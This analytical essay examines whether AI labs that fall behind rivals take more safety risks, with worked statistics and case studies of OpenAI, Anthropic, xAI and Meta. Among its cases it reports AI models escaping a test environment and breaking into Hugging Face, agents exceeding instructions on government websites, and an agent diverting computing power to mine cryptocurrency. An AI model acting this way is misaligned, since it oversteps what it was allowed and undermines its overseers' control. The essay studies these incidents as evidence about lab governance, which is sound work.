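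Delaying every release doesn't have to put a lab further behind each time. The lab can train its next model while it tests the current one, so if it delays each release by two months, it stays two months behind. The gap widens if the lab loses sales and can't afford as many chips for the next model.

Safety work can also take up chips that the lab could have used for training. Brown estimated that the industry's spending on computing for advanced AI was roughly tripling every year. If a lab's computing power grew that fast and it set aside 10% for safety, it would have as much left for training as it had in total about five weeks earlier. With 20% set aside, the gap would be between ten and eleven weeks. These estimates assume that computing power grows as fast as spending and that none of the safety work helps build better models.

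Besides slowing a lab down, caution can strain its relations with suppliers. According to NDTV, Amodei said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic's advocacy on chip policy had made some of its chip suppliers very angry. A supplier that favored other customers could hurt a lab more than a few weeks of testing would.

If caution set labs back much, careful labs should have lost ground by now. But Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, led on capability in late October 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had the next-best grades, were second and third. This is the opposite of the pattern in the table's bottom row. Caution may even help a lab compete. Brown credits Anthropic's growth partly to early staff who joined for its mission, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money".

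But Anthropic's success doesn't prove that caution never sets a lab back. Anthropic might have been further ahead without the 2022 delay, and successful labs can afford more safety staff, which raises their grades. Anthropic has also limited how much ground it is willing to lose. In a 2023 statement, it warned that "excessive caution" would leave safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. A lab that believes this may become less cautious before it falls far behind, so its caution would lose it little ground even if unlimited caution would set it back a lot.

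The direction of the error may also depend on when researchers compare the labs. In 2023, Anthropic was a cautious lab that trailed OpenAI, and including it would have made the trailing group look safer. By late 2026 it was a leading lab with the best safety grade, so including it made the leading group look safer.

### Why measuring position first is not enough

Researchers can rule out the simplest form of reverse causation by recording a lab's position before the conduct they want to explain. A release in June can't have changed where the lab stood in January. But the lab's position in January may reflect its caution the year before, and that same caution may still shape the June release. At Google, for example, company standards had helped keep LaMDA from the public in 2022, and reviewers tried to stop Bard in March 2023.

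The invented labs have this problem too. Although each lab's position comes before its next release, the raw gap is still −2 points. To correct it, researchers would need to compare labs that were equally cautious to begin with, and the obvious way to identify them is by their past conduct.

Comparing labs with the same record on one past release isn't enough to recover the true effect of being behind, which is +10 points. Suppose that in an earlier year half the labs of each kind were behind, so 15% of cautious labs and 45% of hasty labs made a reckless release. Among labs whose earlier release was careful, those now behind would be reckless 26.5% of the time and those now ahead 28%, a gap of −1.5 points. Among labs whose earlier release was reckless, the gap would be +0.6 points.

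Looking at ten earlier releases would help more, but not enough. If researchers separated labs with at most two reckless releases out of ten from labs with three or more, the gaps would still be about 5 and 3 points. Older releases are also a worse guide to how cautious a lab is now, because its staff and leaders change. Labs that fell behind for reasons unrelated to their caution would give a much cleaner comparison.

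## Differences in governance, money and products

Two labs with equally cautious staff might still take different risks. One might have a board that can block a launch and enough cash to wait three months, while the other has neither. Or one might sell software to accountants and the other an image generator to teenagers. Governance, money and products can also affect which lab is ahead, so any of them could be a confounder.

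### Who can stop a release

The legal forms in this table are current as of December 2026. The decision rules come from the labs' safety frameworks as they stood in early June, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Lab | Legal form | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | Chief executive, with the officer in charge of its safety framework | The board, though it has no stated veto |
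| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group | The nonprofit's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Unnamed "governance function" | No committee named |
| Meta | Listed company | Chief AI officer | The board, with unspecified powers |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Not stated | Nobody named |

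Anthropic has made it hard for investors to rush it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and elect most of the directors, four of seven according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). A company owned by seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four of the co-founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

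The trust has less power over any single release. Anthropic must tell the trust and the board about each release decision and the risks behind it, but the institute couldn't establish whether either body can veto a release. Both must approve a release if the case for it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are more dangerous anyway. A trailing lab can make that argument more easily than a leader, so Anthropic would probably need this approval more often if it fell behind.

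OpenAI's nonprofit has a more direct power to halt a release, which its safety committee can use even when the model is within the company's own risk limits, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power, along with a rule that directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff of their own. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI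 Report Card*, a website run by critics.

The committee's powers didn't prevent a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI was close to first place at the time, so trailing far behind can't explain the decision to continue.

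Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 allege that he personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite warnings from staff. Meta calls that account inaccurate and selective. Founder control can also protect a cautious decision, since other shareholders can't remove a founder who delays a profitable product. The effect of founder control on risk therefore depends heavily on the founder's attitude.

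Being behind may itself change a lab's governance. xAI was behind the frontier the whole time between April 2023, when it became a benefit corporation, and May 2024, when it dropped that status. The change was an effect of being behind if xAI made it to raise money more easily and catch up, but not if Musk simply didn't want the obligations.

Leading labs also weaken their governance to raise money. In December 2024, when OpenAI was at or near the frontier, it proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed this to attract investment. It abandoned that part of the plan five months later under outside pressure. But investors don't always insist on control. In November 2026 they bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026), after the company warned them that their votes would generally make no difference.

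### Money and the cost of waiting

OpenAI's finances show how expensive a delay can be. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users*, summarizes reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion. That is $3.75 billion a month, so if OpenAI held back a new model for two months, it would spend $7.5 billion before the model earned anything, more than a third of what it is trying to raise.

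OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric and that most projects should have a horizon of about six months. Safety work that prevents a rare accident would seldom raise revenue that quickly. But three months earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said OpenAI was postponing its stock market listing so it could make decisions that weren't obviously in shareholders' interest. It is too early to tell which statement better predicts how long OpenAI will test its next model.

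Part of the financial pressure came from falling behind. OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled at $50 billion, about 20% below its target, after GPT-6.2 was poorly received. To the extent that customers left for better models, the shortage of money is a mediator and should be counted as part of the effect of being behind.

Anthropic could afford a delay more easily. It reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. According to Vonk, its operating loss over the first nine months was about 4% of its $33.2 billion in revenue, or roughly $1.3 billion. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's cash burn, which can include spending on equipment that companies count as a cost only over several years. Anthropic's founders also told investors that they might move more slowly for safety, even if this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but they have not yet faced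 that choice as leaders of a listed company.

Money also pays for safety researchers, but rich labs don't always hire them. The Future of Life Institute counted the papers each lab had published since 2023 on preventing extreme risks. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none, and neither did xAI, which was worth about $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In 2023, when Anthropic was a startup that had just begun selling a chatbot, it published seven such papers and Meta published none.

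A shortage of money might explain some of the gap for Mistral, which has far less to spend than the American labs. It can't explain Meta's record, and it is now a weaker explanation for xAI's, because xAI's new parent raised $75 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Wealth may even encourage some risks, so researchers shouldn't assume that more money always makes a lab safer. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and the company faced $375 million in penalties. Meta can pay that out of profits, but the same penalty could bankrupt a small lab.

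### The same care, different harms

Each kind of product gives users different ways to cause or suffer harm.

| Product | Harm it makes more likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside a social network | Harmful output spreads in public | Grok on X |
| Image generator | Sexualized pictures of real people | Grok's image editing |
| Companion characters | Emotional dependence and self-harm | Lawsuits over Character.AI, settled in 2026 |
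| Open weights | Users remove safeguards and nobody can recall the model | Mistral 7B |
| Coding tools for business | Automated hacking | Claude Code, used against about 30 targets in 2025 |

If every lab stopped 99% of dangerous requests, a company that offered romantic characters to lonely teenagers would still have many more incidents than one whose customers use its model to check invoices, because it would receive many more dangerous requests. If trailing labs tend to enter riskier consumer markets, counting incidents will make them look less careful even where they aren't.

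A lab's products also affect its position. A popular app earns money for chips and brings in conversations that the lab can use for training. A social network lets a new chatbot reach millions of people on its first day. xAI and Meta had this advantage and still spent long periods behind, so that reach evidently isn't enough to put a lab in front.

Analysts also have to decide which company to attribute an incident to. The Future of Life Institute lists the Character.AI lawsuits under Google, because the families argued that Google had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Counting those cases against Google makes a lab near the frontier look worse.

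### Grok's image scandal

In early January 2026, people on X used Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real people. In one 24-hour period, it generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children.

On 4 January, X warned through its safety account that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Eleven days later, the company said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that the separate Grok app could still make such images, which people could post on X. In March, three teenagers filed a class action against xAI.

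Distribution and content policy both contributed. X gave Grok a huge audience and a supply of other people's photographs, and the public feed showed users what others had got it to do. The content policy determined how many of their requests Grok fulfilled. The number of images was roughly

harmful images = requests for them × share that the system fulfils.

Because the two factors multiply, nobody can divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose a standalone app receives 10,000 requests a day for sexualized images of real people, and the same tool inside a social network receives 100,000. Suppose also that a strict filter lets through 1% of these requests and a lax one 50%.

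| | Strict filter | Lax filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone app | 100 images a day | 5,000 |
| Social network | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Of 50,000 images, taking the tool out of the social network would have prevented 90%, and tightening the filter instead would have prevented 98%. Either change alone would have avoided most of the harm.

The available evidence suggests that content policy mattered more. xAI introduced a restriction within days of the outcry, so it could probably have done so earlier. Google and OpenAI offer image generation to very large audiences, and Meta puts its assistant inside its own social networks, but the Future of Life Institute lists no comparable scandal at any of them. However, people make many images with these companies' tools in private, where researchers can't count them. A better test would compare the number of images per user in the Grok app and in Grok on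 X while both had the same filter, which would show how much the network added.

It is harder to establish whether being behind caused the scandal. Musk bought X in 2022, before he founded xAI, so xAI's access to the network can't be an effect of trailing. Trailing could explain the lax policy if xAI hoped that fewer restrictions would win users from stronger rivals. The policy could also reflect Musk's views, since xAI advertised answers to "spicy questions" from the day it launched Grok. xAI has been both permissive and behind for most of its existence, so there is no earlier period at the frontier for comparison.

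### Counting incidents per use

Dividing incidents by users corrects for a product's popularity. Suppose one lab has 600 million users and 60 serious incidents a year, and another has 30 million users and 9 incidents. The larger lab has almost seven times as many incidents but 0.1 per million users, compared with 0.3 at the smaller lab.

Counting per request instead of per user can reverse the result. If the smaller lab's customers each make five times as many requests, its rate per request is 40% lower than the larger lab's. Counting per request is better when one answer can do the damage, as with weapon instructions or an image, while counting per user suits emotional dependence, which can build up over months of conversation. Researchers could ask labs for both numbers, broken down by product, since an average over all of a lab's products would hide a dangerous one.

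Even a correct rate covers only the incidents that someone noticed. Grok posted its images on a public website owned by one of the world's most famous people, so reporters and researchers could count them within days. A harmful private conversation may become public only if a family finds it and sues. Some incidents are public because the lab reported them. Anthropic disclosed the hacking campaign that used Claude Code, and Alibaba's researchers reported in a paper that one of their AI agents had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A lab that looked less carefully or didn't disclose what it found would have fewer incidents on record.

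Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents nobody found. Suppose reporters discover 30 incidents at a lab and outside testers discover 20, with 12 on both lists. The reporters found 12 of the testers' 20, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together cover 38, so both groups missed about 12. The method assumes that the groups search independently. If testers follow up news stories, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. This error could be smaller for a lab that the press rarely covers, but the lists would also be shorter, which would make the estimate less precise.

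### Which differences to adjust for

Since falling behind can itself change a lab's governance, money and products, researchers should adjust only for what was fixed beforehand.

| | Adjust for | Don't adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal form and voting control before falling behind | A safeguard dropped to attract money for catching up |
| Money | Earlier funding and the owner's other businesses | Sales lost to a better rival |
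| Products | A social network the owner already had | Open weights or a permissive product chosen to catch up |

An illustration shows how much the wrong choice can matter. Take 100 labs at the frontier and 100 similar labs that have fallen behind through bad luck. Only 20 of the leading labs launch a permissive product, but 60 of the trailing ones do, to win back customers. The chance of a reckless release is:

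| | Ordinary product | Permissive product |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 10% | 50% |
| Behind | 15% | 55% |

The leading labs make 8 + 10 = 18 reckless releases and the trailing labs 6 + 33 = 39. Luck alone decided which labs fell behind, so the difference of 21 percentage points is the full effect of being behind. A study that compared only labs with the same kind of product would find 5 points, because it would adjust away the 16 points that arose when falling behind pushed labs into permissive products.

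With real labs, matching on products would have another flaw. A leading lab that launches a permissive product does so without needing to catch up, so its managers are probably hastier than those of a trailing lab with the same product. Because of that difference, the study might even find that being behind makes labs safer.

It isn't always clear whether a difference in governance, money or products came before a lab fell behind or resulted from it. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI started behind, so researchers can safely adjust only for facts from before their founding, such as the founders' earlier careers, the country and the owner's existing businesses. Open weights are especially difficult because Mistral has always published models and also had a competitive reason to do so. Researchers could report estimates with and without adjusting for open weights. The adjusted estimate would be more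 credible if an early document showed that the founders would have published anyway.

### Nine firms and too many explanations

Even a perfect list of confounders would be of limited use with so few labs. The table below sorts the nine firms in the AI Safety Index by three yes-or-no factors. A firm counts as behind if it trailed the top of Epoch AI's index by at least three months in late May 2026.

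| Public benefit corporation | Part of a large company | Chatbot in its own social network | At the frontier | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Anthropic, OpenAI | – |
| No | Yes | No | Google | Alibaba |
| No | Yes | Yes | – | Meta, xAI |
| No | No | No | – | Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

To estimate the effect of being behind, researchers need a leading lab and a trailing lab in the same row. Only Google and Alibaba qualify, and they are in different countries, so adding country as a fourth factor would leave no pair to compare. They also scored almost the same on the Artificial Analysis index in June, so Alibaba may barely have been behind Google.

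Regression estimates the influence of several factors at once, but it can fill the gaps only if we assume that each factor works the same way everywhere. For example, no lab in the table is both a public benefit corporation and part of a large company, so we would have to assume that a large parent has the same effect on a public benefit corporation as on an ordinary company. The model would also have to estimate an average level, the effect of position and the effects of three other factors from nine firms, which would leave four spare pieces of information for judging the error. With four more factors, it would fit the nine grades perfectly whatever they were.

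The factors also overlap. If the three in the table predicted 80% of the variation in firms' positions, controlling for them would make the confidence interval around the effect of being behind about 2.6 times as wide, assuming the unexplained variation in the grades stayed the same. A clear result could easily become uncertain.

Collecting 50 releases from the same nine firms wouldn't solve this, because a lab's legal form and owner rarely change between releases. The sample would still include only two public benefit corporations. Researchers would do better to choose one or two factors in advance, for reasons they can defend, and then calculate how strong the omitted factors would have to be to explain the result.

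### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

The *risk ratio* is the chance of a reckless release among trailing labs divided by the chance among leading labs. If a study found a 40% chance for trailing labs and 20% for leading labs, the risk ratio would be 2. In 2017 the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the *E-value*, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce that ratio if a lab's position had no effect.

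Let a be how many times more common the confounder is among trailing labs than among leading ones, and b how many times more likely it makes a reckless release. The most it can multiply the risk ratio by is

a × b / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the result of setting a and b equal and asking how large they must be to account for the whole observed ratio. For a ratio of 2, this means E² = 2(2E − 1), which gives

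E = 2 + √(2 × 1) ≈ 3.4.

A confounder could therefore explain the whole result if it were 3.4 times as common among trailing labs and made reckless releases 3.4 times as likely. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For example, a confounder 2.5 times as common among trailing labs would have to make reckless releases six times as likely. A confounder only twice as common couldn't explain the whole result, however much it increased the likelihood of reckless releases.

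We can check the formula on the invented cautious and hasty labs. In that example, 41% of trailing labs and 19% of leading ones made a reckless release, a ratio of about 2.2. Hasty labs were 2.3 times as common among trailing labs as among leading ones, and up to four times as likely as cautious labs to be reckless. By the formula, they could have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 1.75, so the true ratio must be at least 1.2. The true ratio, calculated with equal numbers of hasty and cautious labs in both positions, was 35% to 25%, or 1.4.

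Among the nine real firms, governance comes close to the required strength in its association with falling behind. All six trailing firms are ordinary for-profit companies, compared with one of the three at the frontier, so this legal form is three times as common among the trailing firms. To explain a risk ratio of 2, it would also have to make reckless releases four times as likely. That is doubtful because Google is an ordinary for-profit company and its safety score is close to OpenAI's. Legal form may matter mostly as a sign of what the founders wanted.

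Money is a less likely explanation. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large parent and haven't raised the huge sums that Anthropic and OpenAI have. For a lack of money to explain why the six trailing firms are, on average, twice as likely as the leaders to release recklessly, these three would have to be three times as likely to do so as everyone else. But their safety scores average 0.56, not much below the 0.95 average of the three trailing firms with rich parents, while the three leaders average 2.32.

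Product differences could easily be strong enough to explain the result if the study counts incidents. A lab needs an image generator to have a scandal like Grok's, and a lax one inside a social network can produce thousands of harmful images an hour. Two of the six trailing firms have a chatbot in a social network and none of the leaders do, so having one would need to raise the incident rate about fourfold to explain the result. The actual increase could be far larger. Products are a much weaker explanation if the study measures weeks of testing, because a lab can test any product for longer. And if a lab chose its product in order to catch up, the product isn't a confounder, however strong its effect.

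The E-value applies to the combined effect of all the factors a study leaves out. A lab with dismissive founders may also have an ordinary legal form and a permissive product, and together these could reach 3.4 even if none did alone.

The E-value also doesn't account for chance. If four of the six trailing firms and one of the three leaders made a reckless release, the risk ratio would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 11. That interval includes 1, so with only nine firms, a ratio of 2 could arise by chance without any confounder.

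## Comparing a lab with itself as its position changes

A lab's founders and home country can't explain why it tests its models less this year than last year, because they are the same in both years. So researchers who follow one lab as it gains or loses ground don't need to measure these traits or find a second lab that shares them. For example, following one of the invented hasty labs through many releases, both when it was ahead and when it was behind, would show the true effect of 10 percentage points, even if nobody knew the lab was hasty.

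Constant measurement errors cancel out too. If a lab has always published less than it tested, a grade based on its publications will be too low in both years, but the change in the grade can still be right. The errors no longer cancel when the lab's openness changes, as when xAI skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time.

A lab's position is rarely the only thing that changes. In the months when a lab falls behind, it may also get a new head of research, come under a new law, or finish a stronger model that needs longer tests. The whole industry may be speeding up or slowing down. A plain before-and-after comparison includes the effects of all these changes in its estimate of the effect of being behind.

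### Subtracting the industry's change

*Difference-in-differences* takes the change in one lab over a period and subtracts the change in comparison labs over the same period, which removes the changes that all labs share. Suppose a lab tested one model for 30 days, then lost its place at the frontier and tested its next model for 18. Over the same period, labs that kept their positions cut their testing from 28 days to 22 on average.

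| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that lost ground | 30 days | 18 days | −12 |
| Comparison labs | 28 days | 22 days | −6 |
| Difference | +2 | −4 | −6 |

The lab cut its testing from 30 days to 18, but the other labs cut theirs by 6 days without falling behind, perhaps because better tools made tests faster. If the lab had kept its position and made the same 6-day cut, it would have tested for 24 days. The estimated effect of falling behind is therefore a cut of 6 days rather than 12.

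Fixed traits cancel out when we compare changes in testing time. Let a be the lab's usual testing time, b the comparison labs' usual testing time, t the change that all labs share and d the effect of being behind. The lab goes from a to a + t + d, while the comparison labs go from b to b + t. Subtracting the comparison labs' change, t, from the lab's change, t + d, leaves d, whatever a and b were.

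The result can depend on whether researchers measure the change in days or percentages. Suppose the lab had gone from 60 days to 48, while the others still went from 28 to 22. In days, the estimate is again −6. But the lab cut its testing by 20% and the others cut theirs by 21%, so in percentages the estimated effect of losing ground is almost zero. Researchers should choose the unit before they see the data, and report the result in both units if the labs' starting test times were very different.

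The comparison labs also have to be unaffected by the event, which is hard in a race. When Google overtakes OpenAI, Google's position changes too, so Google is a poor comparison. Other labs may hurry because OpenAI is hurrying. If the comparison labs cut 6 days, and 2 of those were a reaction to the first lab's hurrying, the true effect on that lab is −8 days. Comparison labs can also change for reasons of their own. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy and had to withdraw models on government orders, so its conduct that year isn't a reliable measure of the industry's trend.

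A lab often falls behind because its rivals' models have improved more than its own, which also gives the rivals more reason to test. This can make the effect of falling behind look larger than it is. Suppose the comparison labs would have cut 9 days of testing instead of 6 if their new models hadn't become more dangerous. The trailing lab's model didn't become more dangerous, so the lab might have cut its testing to 21 days even without losing ground. The effect of falling behind would then be only −3 days. Researchers could avoid this error by comparing the risk that remains after safeguards instead of days of testing, but they would need to know how much harm each model could enable.

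### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

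Some reports suggest that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* relays a story in The Verge that the company had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward under pressure from competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model further, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

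Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI executives also said that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

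The customer tests don't show whether OpenAI moved up the launch, since it could have finished the model in November and still done so. Simo's statement about the date does contradict The Verge's story, but she had a reason to deny it because customers may distrust a rushed product. BGR's account is second-hand.

Even if the story is right, OpenAI gained 20 days at most by launching on 11 December instead of at the end of the month. None of these accounts shows that the company cut safety tests. The employees who wanted more time may have wanted to make the model more capable, not safer. If OpenAI had already finished its safety tests, moving the launch would have cut short only some marketing preparation.

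Other decisions from those weeks look cautious. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported the day before the launch that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, and that it would set up a council of outside security experts. The code red also delayed work on autonomous agents, which can do kinds of damage that a chatbot can't. Falling behind could therefore have made OpenAI hurry one product and postpone a riskier one, and a study of GPT-5.2 alone would miss the second effect.

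The episode is also a weak example of being behind. OpenAI trailed Gemini 3 for less than a month before it released GPT-5.2, which tied with Gemini 3 Pro on Artificial Analysis' coding index, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. OpenAI wouldn't count as behind under a rule that requires two indexes to put a lab at least three months back. But most of the race models predict that close followers will hurry, so the short gap isn't a reason to ignore the case.

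OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company had also declared earlier code reds, and described them as a way to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). If OpenAI was comfortably ahead during some of them, researchers could check whether the company tested less during every code red or only during those that followed a rival's success.

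A difference-in-differences estimate would require the number of days OpenAI spent on safety tests for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the same figures for labs that kept their positions. Release dates are a poor substitute. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 less than one month after that. But Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that executives said they were developing several releases at the same time, so a shorter gap between launches doesn't mean shorter tests.

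### The training pauses of 2026

Eight months later, OpenAI slowed down. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work piece by piece under tighter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability. It said the new security work had caused great cost and delays, and that its new monitoring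 required about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI halted training again in September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents looking for information from the Securities and Exchange Commission reposted public material elsewhere on the internet, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

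Condon counts this as the second pause in three months, after one in July. The August announcement described work from the preceding weeks, so the pause it disclosed may overlap with the July one. Researchers who counted press reports could record three pauses when there were two.

These pauses seem to contradict the claim about trailing labs. In August, OpenAI and xAI were tied just behind Anthropic. OpenAI paused, while Anthropic kept going. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

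But OpenAI had stronger reasons to stop. Its models had escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic's had gained unauthorized access after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. OpenAI's framework also required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lab with a comfortable lead might have paused longer in the same situation. If OpenAI would have paused for six weeks as a clear leader, being behind cut the pause by four weeks, even though OpenAI still looked more careful than Anthropic.

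The whole industry was also under pressure to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By mid-August all the frontier companies had signed a letter about pacing development, and every major lab had reported cyber incidents. Subtracting the change at other labs would remove this shared pressure, but not the effect of the Hugging Face incident, which put far more pressure on OpenAI than on anyone else.

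OpenAI's staff was changing too. Its heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, along with a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the threat of resignations made the company more careful in August. But the people who had already left weren't there to object to a later release, so OpenAI wasn't quite the same lab in December as it had been in August.

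### A delayed stock listing and weaker sales

On 11 September 2026, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year, saying it would be an "ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI already had other reasons to wait. Yildirim recounts that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly suggested listing in 2027 because the company was missing revenue targets while its spending commitments grew. In June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Ma writes that a top consideration then was the performance of SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after their listing and then quickly fallen. Altman may have been sincere, since a decision can have several motives, but the company might well have postponed the listing even if safety had not been a concern.

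OpenAI's delay in going public is weak evidence of caution, because a company can stay private without testing its models any longer. The delay keeps OpenAI away from public shareholders who might object to a pause, but it also leaves the company dependent on private investors, who can refuse to fund it.

OpenAI's business weakened after the September pause. Revenue was flat and GPT-6.2 was poorly received. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had also lowered both its target valuation and the amount it was trying to raise. On capability it was still close to the top, one point behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index in late October. Whether OpenAI had lost ground therefore depends on whether an analyst uses revenue or benchmarks to measure its position.

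The pauses may have contributed to the weak sales. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. If the lost weeks delayed GPT-6.2 or made it worse, this is reverse causation, because caution in September weakened the company's position in December. None of the sources shows how large that effect was.

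By December, president Greg Brockman's memo had made revenue the top business metric. This could be the start of the behavior the claim predicts, but Brockman tied the change to the coming stock listing, which would make any company watch its revenue. OpenAI also isn't desperate, since a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend that money, it would last almost three years at this year's rate of $45 billion.

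OpenAI's next major model offers a better test than any of these statements. Researchers could write down now which measures they will use, such as days of outside testing before staff can use the model, and which labs they will compare OpenAI with. If OpenAI then cut testing more than its rivals did, that would support the claim, provided the new model was at least as dangerous as the last.

### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

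Meta moved in the opposite direction, from far behind to near the frontier. Its Llama 4 models got a poor reception in April 2025, and the company stayed far behind in public rankings until it released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026.

On the same day, Meta replaced its safety framework with a stricter one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the new version covers more kinds of risk and adds a section on loss of control, meaning that a model acts in ways people can't stop. Meta also published a long safety report on Muse Spark, which it had tested for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks before and after adding safeguards. Meta concluded that Muse Spark couldn't act autonomously enough to pose a loss-of-control risk.

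Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's next index. The change in rank slightly exaggerates its improvement, since a firm can climb when others get worse. Meta's grade rose only from D to D+, while xAI's fell from D to F.

Whether Meta's case supports the claim depends on how researchers measure its position. Meta was far behind in the public ranking until the day it published the new framework. By that measure, it became more careful while it was trailing, which counts against the claim. But Meta's engineers knew they had a much stronger model. If the company wrote the framework because it expected to be near the front, catching up made it more careful, which supports the claim. Dated drafts of the framework and the first internal test results for Muse Spark could show which came first.

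Meta had also reorganized its AI leadership in 2025. The new leaders could have produced both the stronger model and the stricter framework, without either causing the other. Leadership would then be a confounder, unless Meta hired the new leaders because Llama 4 had failed. In that case, being behind would have made the company safer by prompting the change in leadership.

Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, after publishing those of Llama 4. The protections it describes for Muse Spark include monitoring live traffic and adding guardrails to its own products, neither of which it could do for copies of a model that people run on their own computers. Some of the improvement therefore comes from how Meta released the model, and would have occurred even if its staff were no more careful than before. If Meta closed the model because it finally had something that rivals would want to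 copy, the closure is a mediator and belongs in the effect of catching up, but not if the new leaders simply preferred closed models.

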